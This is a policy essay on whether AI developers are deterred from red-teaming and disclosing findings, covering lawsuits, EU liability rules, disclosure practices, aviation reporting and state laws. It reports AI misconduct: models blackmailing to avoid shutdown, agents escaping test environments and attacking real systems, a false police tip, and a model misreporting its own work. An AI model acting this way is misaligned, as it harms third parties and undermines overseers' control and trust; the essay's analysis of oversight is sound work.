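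Private lawsuits may also have kept serious violations out of the figures. Anyone harmed by illegal emissions could use a company's disclosure against it, even if the EPA had forgiven the violation. A paperwork violation that the company had already corrected generally couldn't support such a suit. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest that some companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract regulators from worse ones. *Should You Turn Yourself In? The Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* gives that suspicion some support, since it found that facilities that disclosed hazardous-waste violations were less likely to be inspected afterwards.

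It is impossible to tell from these figures whether companies searched harder. Nobody knows how many audits they carried out, and Pfaff and Sanchirico think many probably never came to the EPA's attention. A company that looked for everything, quietly fixed the worst problems and reported only its missing forms would look the same in the data as one that had checked only its forms.

Later research has the same limitation. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 violators that didn't. Large companies used it more, again mostly for reporting violations, and there was no evidence that inspections made companies more likely to come forward. Short and Toffel disagreed on the last point in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), where they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after recent enforcement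 action. Facilities were also more likely to disclose where the law gave them immunity, which is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting but doesn't show that it encourages companies to look for violations.

A similar policy for AI would probably produce reports of minor violations, such as late paperwork, before reports of serious ones, such as models escaping from test environments. Copying the EPA's exclusion for serious harm would be a particular problem, because dangerous capabilities are what red teams most need to find. Safe harbours, which protect good-faith testing or reporting from punishment, would also leave a gap if they bound the regulator but private plaintiffs could still sue. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite a 1996 argument by Dana that making audits privileged weakens a company's incentive to prevent and fix violations, because the company has less to fear from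 those violations in court.

### Warnings and test incidents in the 2026 lawsuits

Lawsuits against AI developers in November 2026 show how plaintiffs use a company's own words. On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems.

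The plaintiffs base part of their case on the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing that "Defendants are not wrong".

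These are mostly predictions about future AI rather than red-teaming results, and the court has not yet ruled on whether they support the plaintiffs' claims. But the plaintiffs also rely on incidents, including one Anthropic had disclosed in October, in which one of its models submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could also ask for test records.

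The choice of defendants suggests that developers who respond by saying less would gain limited protection. The nonprofits sued Meta even though Mark Zuckerberg has spoken more mildly, about "safety concerns" and keeping humanity in control.

The plaintiffs also used Anthropic's share prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. US securities law lets investors sue a company that omits an important risk from its prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to describe the dangers of its products. It spent 90 pages on risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

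Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November. Two days later, the nonprofits cited the new version in court because it said a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. A disclosure that protects Anthropic against claims by its investors can thus help other plaintiffs. If the statement is correct, developers also can't fully insure themselves against the largest harms, which limits how much insurance can encourage them to stay ignorant of risks.

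Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Prospectuses routinely list everything that could go wrong, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had, if anything, played down the danger from AI by mentioning existential risk only briefly.

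On 16 November, four days after the nonprofits brought their case, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. His suit is closer to red teaming. It concerns an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

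In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta uses OpenAI's knowledge as evidence against it. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. He notes that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

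But Bonta also blames OpenAI for what it didn't know. He alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If a court accepts this argument, poor monitoring will be no defence. Withholding records didn't keep OpenAI out of court either. Bonta complains that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and he cites this as a further reason for the court to act. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

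The California case adds a risk missing from the earlier examples, which is that the test itself can cause harm. A developer that removes a model's safeguards to see what it can do may have to pay for any harm the model causes. That gives developers a reason to build safer test environments, but they could also respond by running fewer dangerous tests.

Some plaintiffs want courts to require outside checks. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The judge has not ruled. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

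### The EU's rule on withheld evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon change what a company gains by having no red-teaming findings on file. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective products and counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

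A developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold, so it doesn't face the first presumption for lacking them. Still, it gains little from not testing. It can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but that defence depends on the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, not on what the developer knew. EU countries can also rule out the defence for some products.

The presumption about complexity should also make it easier for victims to win against a developer with no records. In the earlier example, a test record let victims prove their case every time. Without testing, the developer had a 60% chance of having to pay, so it chose not to test. If the new rule raised that chance above 64%, testing would become the cheaper choice.

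Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under other laws, where ignorance may still be a defence.

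## What AI developers have tested, published and withheld

Fear of lawsuits, bad publicity or helping rivals gives developers a reason to hold back on red teaming. Those that do might test less, for example by giving testers days instead of months. They might test more narrowly, leaving out questions that could have awkward answers. Or they might test as much as before but publish less.

Less testing or narrower testing would support the worry that developers avoid looking for problems. Publishing less would show only that they withhold findings. A developer that tests less may also just be in a hurry. Its missing results could help distinguish haste from fear, because haste should delay good and bad results alike, while a developer that fears its findings should keep publishing the good ones.

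### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The most direct evidence of reduced testing dates from April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4's testers had had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for help with making biological weapons. If so, its testing had become narrower as well as shorter.

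The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation could be part of the explanation, since software can try more attacks in a day than a person can in a month, but it fits less well with the testers' complaint that they lacked resources and were doing less thorough work. The sources blamed competition, and these accounts don't suggest that OpenAI was afraid of what the tests might find.

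OpenAI has since begun testing models like GPT-6 Astra for alignment, meaning how well they do what people want, before its own staff can use them. It also describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra.

### Models released without a system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, its name for a system card, at the time. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised such reports to the US government and at an international summit. Three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card that one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June. Google said it would issue a more complete report "once per model family", according to Fortune.

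PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that the first version of the card did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them 12 days later but did not name them. A spokesperson said that the model had been tested before its release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The next month OpenAI promised to publish its internal safety results more often and opened a website for them (Briefly, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*). Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although its founder, Elon Musk, has called AI more "dangerous than nukes" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released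 xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI published a card in August.

These cases show that companies published late or published little, not that they tested less. Google eventually released a fuller report, so a wish to hide bad results doesn't explain the delay well. Still, a late report attracts less attention than one published on launch day, and customers who started using the model in March did so without it.

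Reports can also reveal gaps in what a company tested, even when the company publishes a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, compares the tests that developers report. In July 2025 its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed more than ten tests by Anthropic of whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and none by the Chinese company DeepSeek for its R1 model. In November an updated *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that Anthropic had concentrated on biological weapons when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had not tested for chemical ones. Biological weapons could kill more people, so focusing on them may have been a sensible use of limited time.

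### Falling transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, from the sources of their training data to their safety tests. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost six or fewer.

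These averages make the decline look larger than it was. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Only seven companies wrote reports for the researchers in 2025, half as many as the year before, and the researchers had to gather public information on the other six themselves. But Meta and OpenAI both wrote reports, so a lack of cooperation doesn't explain why their scores fell.

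In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could make lawsuits more likely. We would expect this pattern if developers feared their findings, and haste alone doesn't explain it. But the index doesn't show whether the other nine companies skipped the risk tests, ran them and withheld the results, or published them late.

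On average, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about them. G, the developer's gain from good news, is larger when customers read the reports.

### Claude Opus 4's blackmail

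Anthropic, by contrast, published troubling test results in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The card was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of whether a model might act against people's wishes. In one test, the model worked for an invented company, learned from internal emails that it would be shut down, and threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In some tests, it resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct up to 96% of the time, according to The Jerusalem Post.

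A year later, newspapers were still running headlines about the behaviour, such as Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, although by then Anthropic said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive.

In a follow-up study in June 2025, Anthropic found that other companies' models did the same. GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 each resorted to blackmail in 80% of runs of one test. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card two months earlier. A year later, headlines still named Claude, so Anthropic attracted attention for a flaw that its rivals shared.

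The bad publicity from the blackmail story doesn't seem to have done much damage to Anthropic's business. In December 2025, Wan and colleagues described it as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. Anthropic might have grown faster without the story, but B, the loss from bad news, can't have been crippling.

In October 2025 Anthropic ran the blackmail tests on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and decided not to publish the full results. According to a passage from the system card that Willison (2025) reproduced, the model had often said that it thought it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust it to behave the same way in a real situation. A model that recognises a test will probably behave better than usual, so the unpublished results may well have made Anthropic look better than it should, and withholding them may not be a sign that the company has learned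 to say less.

### Risk reports with worse news

Anthropic has also published reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of doing so through their own actions. It also published less favorable information.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, when operating a computer in tests, had sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways". NDTV left that qualification out of its headline, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

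The August 2026 report included mistakes by Anthropic's own staff, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and had let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. It had also often exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to make its reasoning look good instead of revealing what it is doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described another failure and said that the August report corrected an earlier safety report, which it called "not a common document".

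These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic looks for problems and publishes some that embarrass it, but weaker evidence that it does so voluntarily. A company that publishes regular reports can't easily stop without arousing suspicion, and new laws require some of this reporting.

### The incidents of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July seems to have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising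 that its target was real, according to The Decoder.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported in September that Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts for such cases and found four. *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) described the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 spent hours on the real internet trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. If OpenAI's disclosure did prompt the search, Anthropic responded to a rival's finding by testing more, which is the opposite of free-riding. One would expect that response when developers can check a published finding only by examining their own models.

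Both companies also paused some of their training. OpenAI did so for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring of models. It announced in August that it was pausing some work, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Axios covered the announcement under the headline *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which made caution sound like defeat. Two weeks later, Axios reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

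On 9 October Anthropic published another report, on actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The model had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms it should not have and bypassed restrictions to reach public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic rated these incidents less severe than the earlier ones. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

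Journalists presented the report very differently. Most readers would probably find the headline of Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, milder than that of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems, IANS reported. Philadelphia police, who had received a false murder tip from Claude, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Five weeks after the report appeared, the nonprofits suing the AI companies cited it in court.

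Anthropic brought a lot of trouble on itself by publishing the October report, but it may not have had much choice. If a model threatens to blackmail an imaginary executive in a laboratory test, outsiders won't learn of it unless the developer reveals it. But an attack on somebody else's website leaves traces that the owner can find, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew of the attack. A developer that expects others to discover an incident has good reason to announce it first. The October report is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary openness than the Opus 4 system card.

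### Why Anthropic cut off internet access

In October Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The tests had affected people who never agreed to take part, and a careful researcher would stop them for that reason alone. The suspension could still look like a retreat from testing, because it also rules out embarrassing findings about what a model does on real websites.

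Anthropic's other decisions fit this explanation. After the summer's incidents, it paused evaluations and restarted them under stricter controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that when Anthropic cut off internet access in October, it also said it would improve its monitoring and report on its models' behaviour more often. Monitoring produces findings of its own, so a company that wanted to know less would be unlikely to add it.

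Anthropic had a good reason for the decision, but it could still reduce what the company learns. Some behaviour may appear only on real websites, and a model may recognise a test more easily when it runs on copies. Haiku 4.5 showed how much that recognition can matter. Anthropic will lose little if it builds realistic copies or restores access under tighter controls. Otherwise, its testing will be narrower than before.

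### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers fear what red teaming will find. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release because of safety. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up a product it could have sold.

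OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained these results to the *Journal* in an interview.

Zeff treated the decision as a sign that misbehaving agents could slow the whole industry. Customers had never used the model, so they had little to complain about, and some may have been reassured that a bad result could stop a launch. California sued OpenAI seven weeks later over the attack on Hugging Face, not over the decision.

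In September, OpenAI had more reason than usual to be careful, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its agents had attacked another company two months before. Its behaviour that month therefore can't show how thoroughly it tested models in quieter times, such as April 2025.

### How quieter rivals fared

Companies that published less also drew criticism. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute, TIME reported. But Google also said it gave the institute the model only after the March release, too late for the institute's findings to affect the decision to launch.

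Safety specialists penalise secrecy as well. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade in its safety index, though only a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's openness and the quality of its tests for deceptive behaviour. So a developer can gain a little from publishing.

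Companies that disclosed less faced milder criticism, however. Critics could complain that Google's report was late or that xAI's was missing, but they couldn't quote frightening results from unpublished reports. A model that blackmails an executive interests far more people than a late or missing report, which mainly concerns lawmakers and specialists.

There is less evidence of how customers reacted than of how journalists did. Reece (2025), an OpenAI customer, found it "a little concerning" that the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but did not want to overreact. One blogger's reaction can't show how millions of users felt, but it fits the idea that a company loses few sales by not publishing a report. If so, a developer with bad results would do better to publish nothing than to publish them, at least until somebody else discovered the flaw.

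### Haste, cost, secrecy and marketing

Haste is a better explanation than fear for OpenAI's shortened tests, because the newspaper's sources gave it as the reason. It also explains Google's late report. But both motives can be present at once, since a developer in a hurry has to choose which tests to drop and may drop those whose findings would cause the most trouble.

A shortage of staff or money explains some missing reports, since one company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare one. But it can't explain the overall pattern, because two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66 on the transparency index, far above Google and Meta, which have much more money. Thorough testing takes more staff time and money than writing about it, so a shortage of either may limit testing more than publication.

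Companies do keep some secrets from rivals. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* says Anthropic withholds details of its training data "to protect competitive advantages". But a company that mainly wanted to hide its models' abilities would withhold capability test results, which nearly every developer publishes. The wish to keep secrets from rivals therefore explains missing details of training data and test methods better than it explains missing risk results.

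Marketing could explain some of the openness. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power, as critics said of the warning about Claude Mythos Preview, and a model clever enough to blackmail someone may impress some customers. Marketing is a less plausible reason for Anthropic to admit that contractors had used its models without biological safeguards, or that Claude had sent a false tip to the police.

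Even if these explanations are right, developers may also fear what the tests would find. That fear would best explain why 12 companies published capability tests but only four published risk tests at release. It is least consistent with Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Incentives also differ between developers. Anthropic has built its reputation partly on safety, so it gains more than xAI does from being open and loses more if it is caught hiding something.

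### Effort that outsiders can't see

Published reports don't show whether developers test less than they otherwise would, because outsiders mostly can't see how much they test. Suppose one developer runs 200 tests, finds 20 flaws and publishes five of them. Another runs 50 tests, finds five flaws and publishes them all. Both system cards would list five flaws, even though the first developer withheld 15 and the second ran far fewer tests. If a third developer ran only five tests and found no flaws, its card would look better than either.

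Figures on effort would help, but readers would need something to compare them with. The size of a search of 481 million transcripts doesn't show which tests Anthropic considered and decided not to run. Outsiders also have trouble checking the tests that developers report. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for others to repeat it. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

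A fall in testing could therefore go unnoticed unless someone inside the company talked about it. The best evidence of one so far came from eight people who told a newspaper that OpenAI had shortened its tests.

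## Who should see the findings, and when

Lawmakers want a more dependable way than press leaks to find out what developers know about their models. They have options between full publication and secrecy, such as requiring a developer to show its findings only to officials, or to publish them once it has had time to fix the flaws. The choice affects what the public and rivals learn, and also how much developers find, because a developer that dislikes the rule may do less red teaming.

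### Six rules compared

The developer in the earlier example would gain $7 million from fixes and good news by running its $3 million test, but would lose $5 million if it had to publish everything. It would run the test if the losses from publishing came to less than $4 million. A disclosure rule could therefore keep the test worthwhile by cutting those losses by more than a fifth, without having to hide everything.

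In the same example, the total gain to everyone, after costs, is $16 million if a test's findings reach rivals and $13 million if they don't, so even a secret test is worth far more than no test.

| Rule | Effect on the decision to look | What the public learns | What rivals learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish all findings | Discourages looking, especially for flaws that are hard to fix | Everything found | Everything found |
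| Publish which tests were run, but not the results | Makes a skipped test visible | How hard the developer looked | Which dangers it takes seriously |
| Report to a regulator in confidence | Avoids bad publicity, but the regulator may block a launch | Nothing directly | Nothing, unless the regulator tells them |
| Publish after a delay for repair | Softens the bad news | Everything, but late | Everything, but late |
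| Report anonymously | Protects the developer if others could have sent the report | The flaw, but not whose it is | The flaw |
| Safe harbour for flaws found and fixed | Removes a penalty and rewards repair | Only what the rule makes a condition of protection | The same as the public |

Publishing a list of tests would let outsiders distinguish a developer that ran 200 tests from one that ran five. Developers would still fear bad news, since customers may assume that an unpublished result is a bad one. People suing the developer could also use the list to work out which records to ask for.

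Confidential reporting does better in that respect, and Ding's model suggests that it can also keep rivals from speeding up. But the developer's biggest loss may come from the regulator. A developer that expects officials to stop a launch after a bad result could fear a private report as much as a public one.

Delaying publication helps most when the findings would be useful to attackers, because the developer can fix the flaw before they learn of it. A delay does less for the developer's reputation, because fixing a flaw doesn't prevent bad press, as Anthropic found with Claude's blackmail. It can endanger rivals' customers if the same attack works on several models and only one developer has had time to prepare. The usual answer in computer security is coordinated disclosure, telling everyone who has to fix the flaw before telling the public.

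Anonymous reporting works best when a report could have come from many developers. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and their models differ enough that a useful description of a finding would often identify the developer.

A safe harbour for repaired flaws gives developers a reason to look for them and fix them. But some of the most important findings, such as the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, cannot be fixed quickly. US experience with leniency for companies that audit themselves also suggests that most reports would concern paperwork.

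### Why a duty to disclose needs a duty to test

If the law requires only disclosure, the developer in the example can avoid $5 million of losses by not testing. If the law also requires the test, running it would cost the developer $1 million more than it gains, so the developer will comply if it expects to lose more than $1 million by breaking the law. With a $3 million fine, the chance of getting caught has to be above one in three. A $1 million fine would never be enough on its own.

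Officials can easily catch a developer that ran no test, but a weak test is much harder to spot. Suppose half of all models have a certain flaw, and a skilled tester working on a flawed model has a 1% chance of finding the flaw each hour. Ten hours of work would find it about 10% of the time, and 200 hours about 87% of the time. After either test, a developer could truthfully report that it had tested for the flaw and found nothing. But the chance that its model had the flaw would still be 47% after ten hours, compared with 12% after 200 hours.

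A law could require 200 hours of red teaming, but if the developer used testers with only a 0.05% chance of success per hour, those hours would achieve no more than ten hours of skilled work. Requirements for staff, computing and access to the model would close some of these loopholes, but a developer determined to find little could look for others.

It would be better to measure what a team can find. An inspector could plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the team finds it. Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Planted flaws can only test for dangers the inspector has already thought of, but they would expose a team that wasn't really trying.

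Even a developer that wants to find everything can struggle to judge whether it has searched hard enough. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, it first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company widened the search to 481 million transcripts only after that. A regulator that read about the first search would have had no reason to doubt it. The gap was exposed because METR had requested records, which suggests that outsiders should be able to ask for raw records as well as summaries.

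### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has the best-known system for collecting confidential reports of safety problems. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in the same way and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

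The US Federal Aviation Administration started a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began receiving the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report. NASA's staff remove identifying details, alert anyone who can fix an urgent hazard, and put many of the reports in a public database. NASA has received more than two million reports.

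People who report get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report against them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension as long as the person

- broke the rule by accident,
- sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

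The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or violations that show a person is unfit for the job. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to investigators, with the names attached.

Aviation's exclusions suit AI better than the Environmental Protection Agency's, which also rule out protection for violations that could cause serious harm but haven't. A pilot who almost hits another plane can get protection, because nobody was hurt and others can learn from the near miss. A dangerous capability that a red team finds before release is the AI equivalent, so a rule modelled on aviation's would protect the developer.

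The choice of NASA also matters. US AI developers mostly report to bodies that can act against them or that work closely with those that can. A developer might be franker with a recipient that had the expertise to understand its findings but no say over a model's release. But somebody needs to be able to stop a dangerous release, and NASA's programme never had to do that.

In other ways aviation is an easier case. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, and it protects individuals, while most of the bad publicity from an AI finding falls on a company. More importantly, the programme rewards pilots for reporting near misses that have already happened to them, so they don't have to go looking for any. A similar programme for AI would probably bring in more reports of agents that misbehaved at work, but it would do little to make a developer pay for red teaming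 it could avoid. The number of reports also wouldn't show how common a problem was, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

### What the laws require

No US law yet combines a detailed duty to test with protection for what the tests find.

| Law or proposal | What developers must test | Who sees the results | What is protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force | What their own published plans promise | The public, in summary; a state office | Trade secrets and security; reports to the state |
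| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The public, in summary; a state office | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same, with outside audits from 2028 | The public, in summary; auditors; state officials | Confidential reporting channels |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Four named dangers and any others they identify | The EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Trade secrets and security |
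| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | Nothing by law | Federal agencies | Unknown, as the terms are secret |
| Federal bills of late 2026 | Models would face federal evaluations | A new federal regulator | Varies by bill |

California's law is the model for the other two state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for such risks. With each new model, it must also publish summaries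 of the risk assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework and of their results.

The law requires developers to keep their promises about testing. A developer that promises 200 tests and runs 150 has broken the law and may have to pay up to $1 million, while one that promises 50 and runs all 50 has not. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. However, they can't secretly weaken a promise later, because they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

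The law has looser reporting rules for red-team findings than for real incidents. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as such an incident, but only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a red team sets out to provoke this deception and succeeds, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident, although the result may still belong in the public summary. This exception protects the incentive to look for deception, because without it the most thorough red teams would generate the most incident reports.

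The deadline has the opposite effect, because it runs from discovery, and a developer with poor monitoring discovers incidents later, or never. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows only 72 hours, but that period also starts once the developer has learned enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If California's attorney general is right that OpenAI learned of its attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face got in touch, a deadline counted from discovery would have given OpenAI extra time because it had missed the attack.

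Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that the state will share incident reports with legislators and the governor, but may redact those copies. From 2027 the public will get an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, the state may have to leave out a lot to keep the report anonymous.

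Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, so readers know that something is missing, and they must keep the original for five years. That original could become evidence, because the exemption from records requests only stops members of the public from getting a report from the state office. A court can still order the developer to hand over its own copy. Neither California's law nor New York's gives developers a safe harbour from lawsuits over what their tests reveal.

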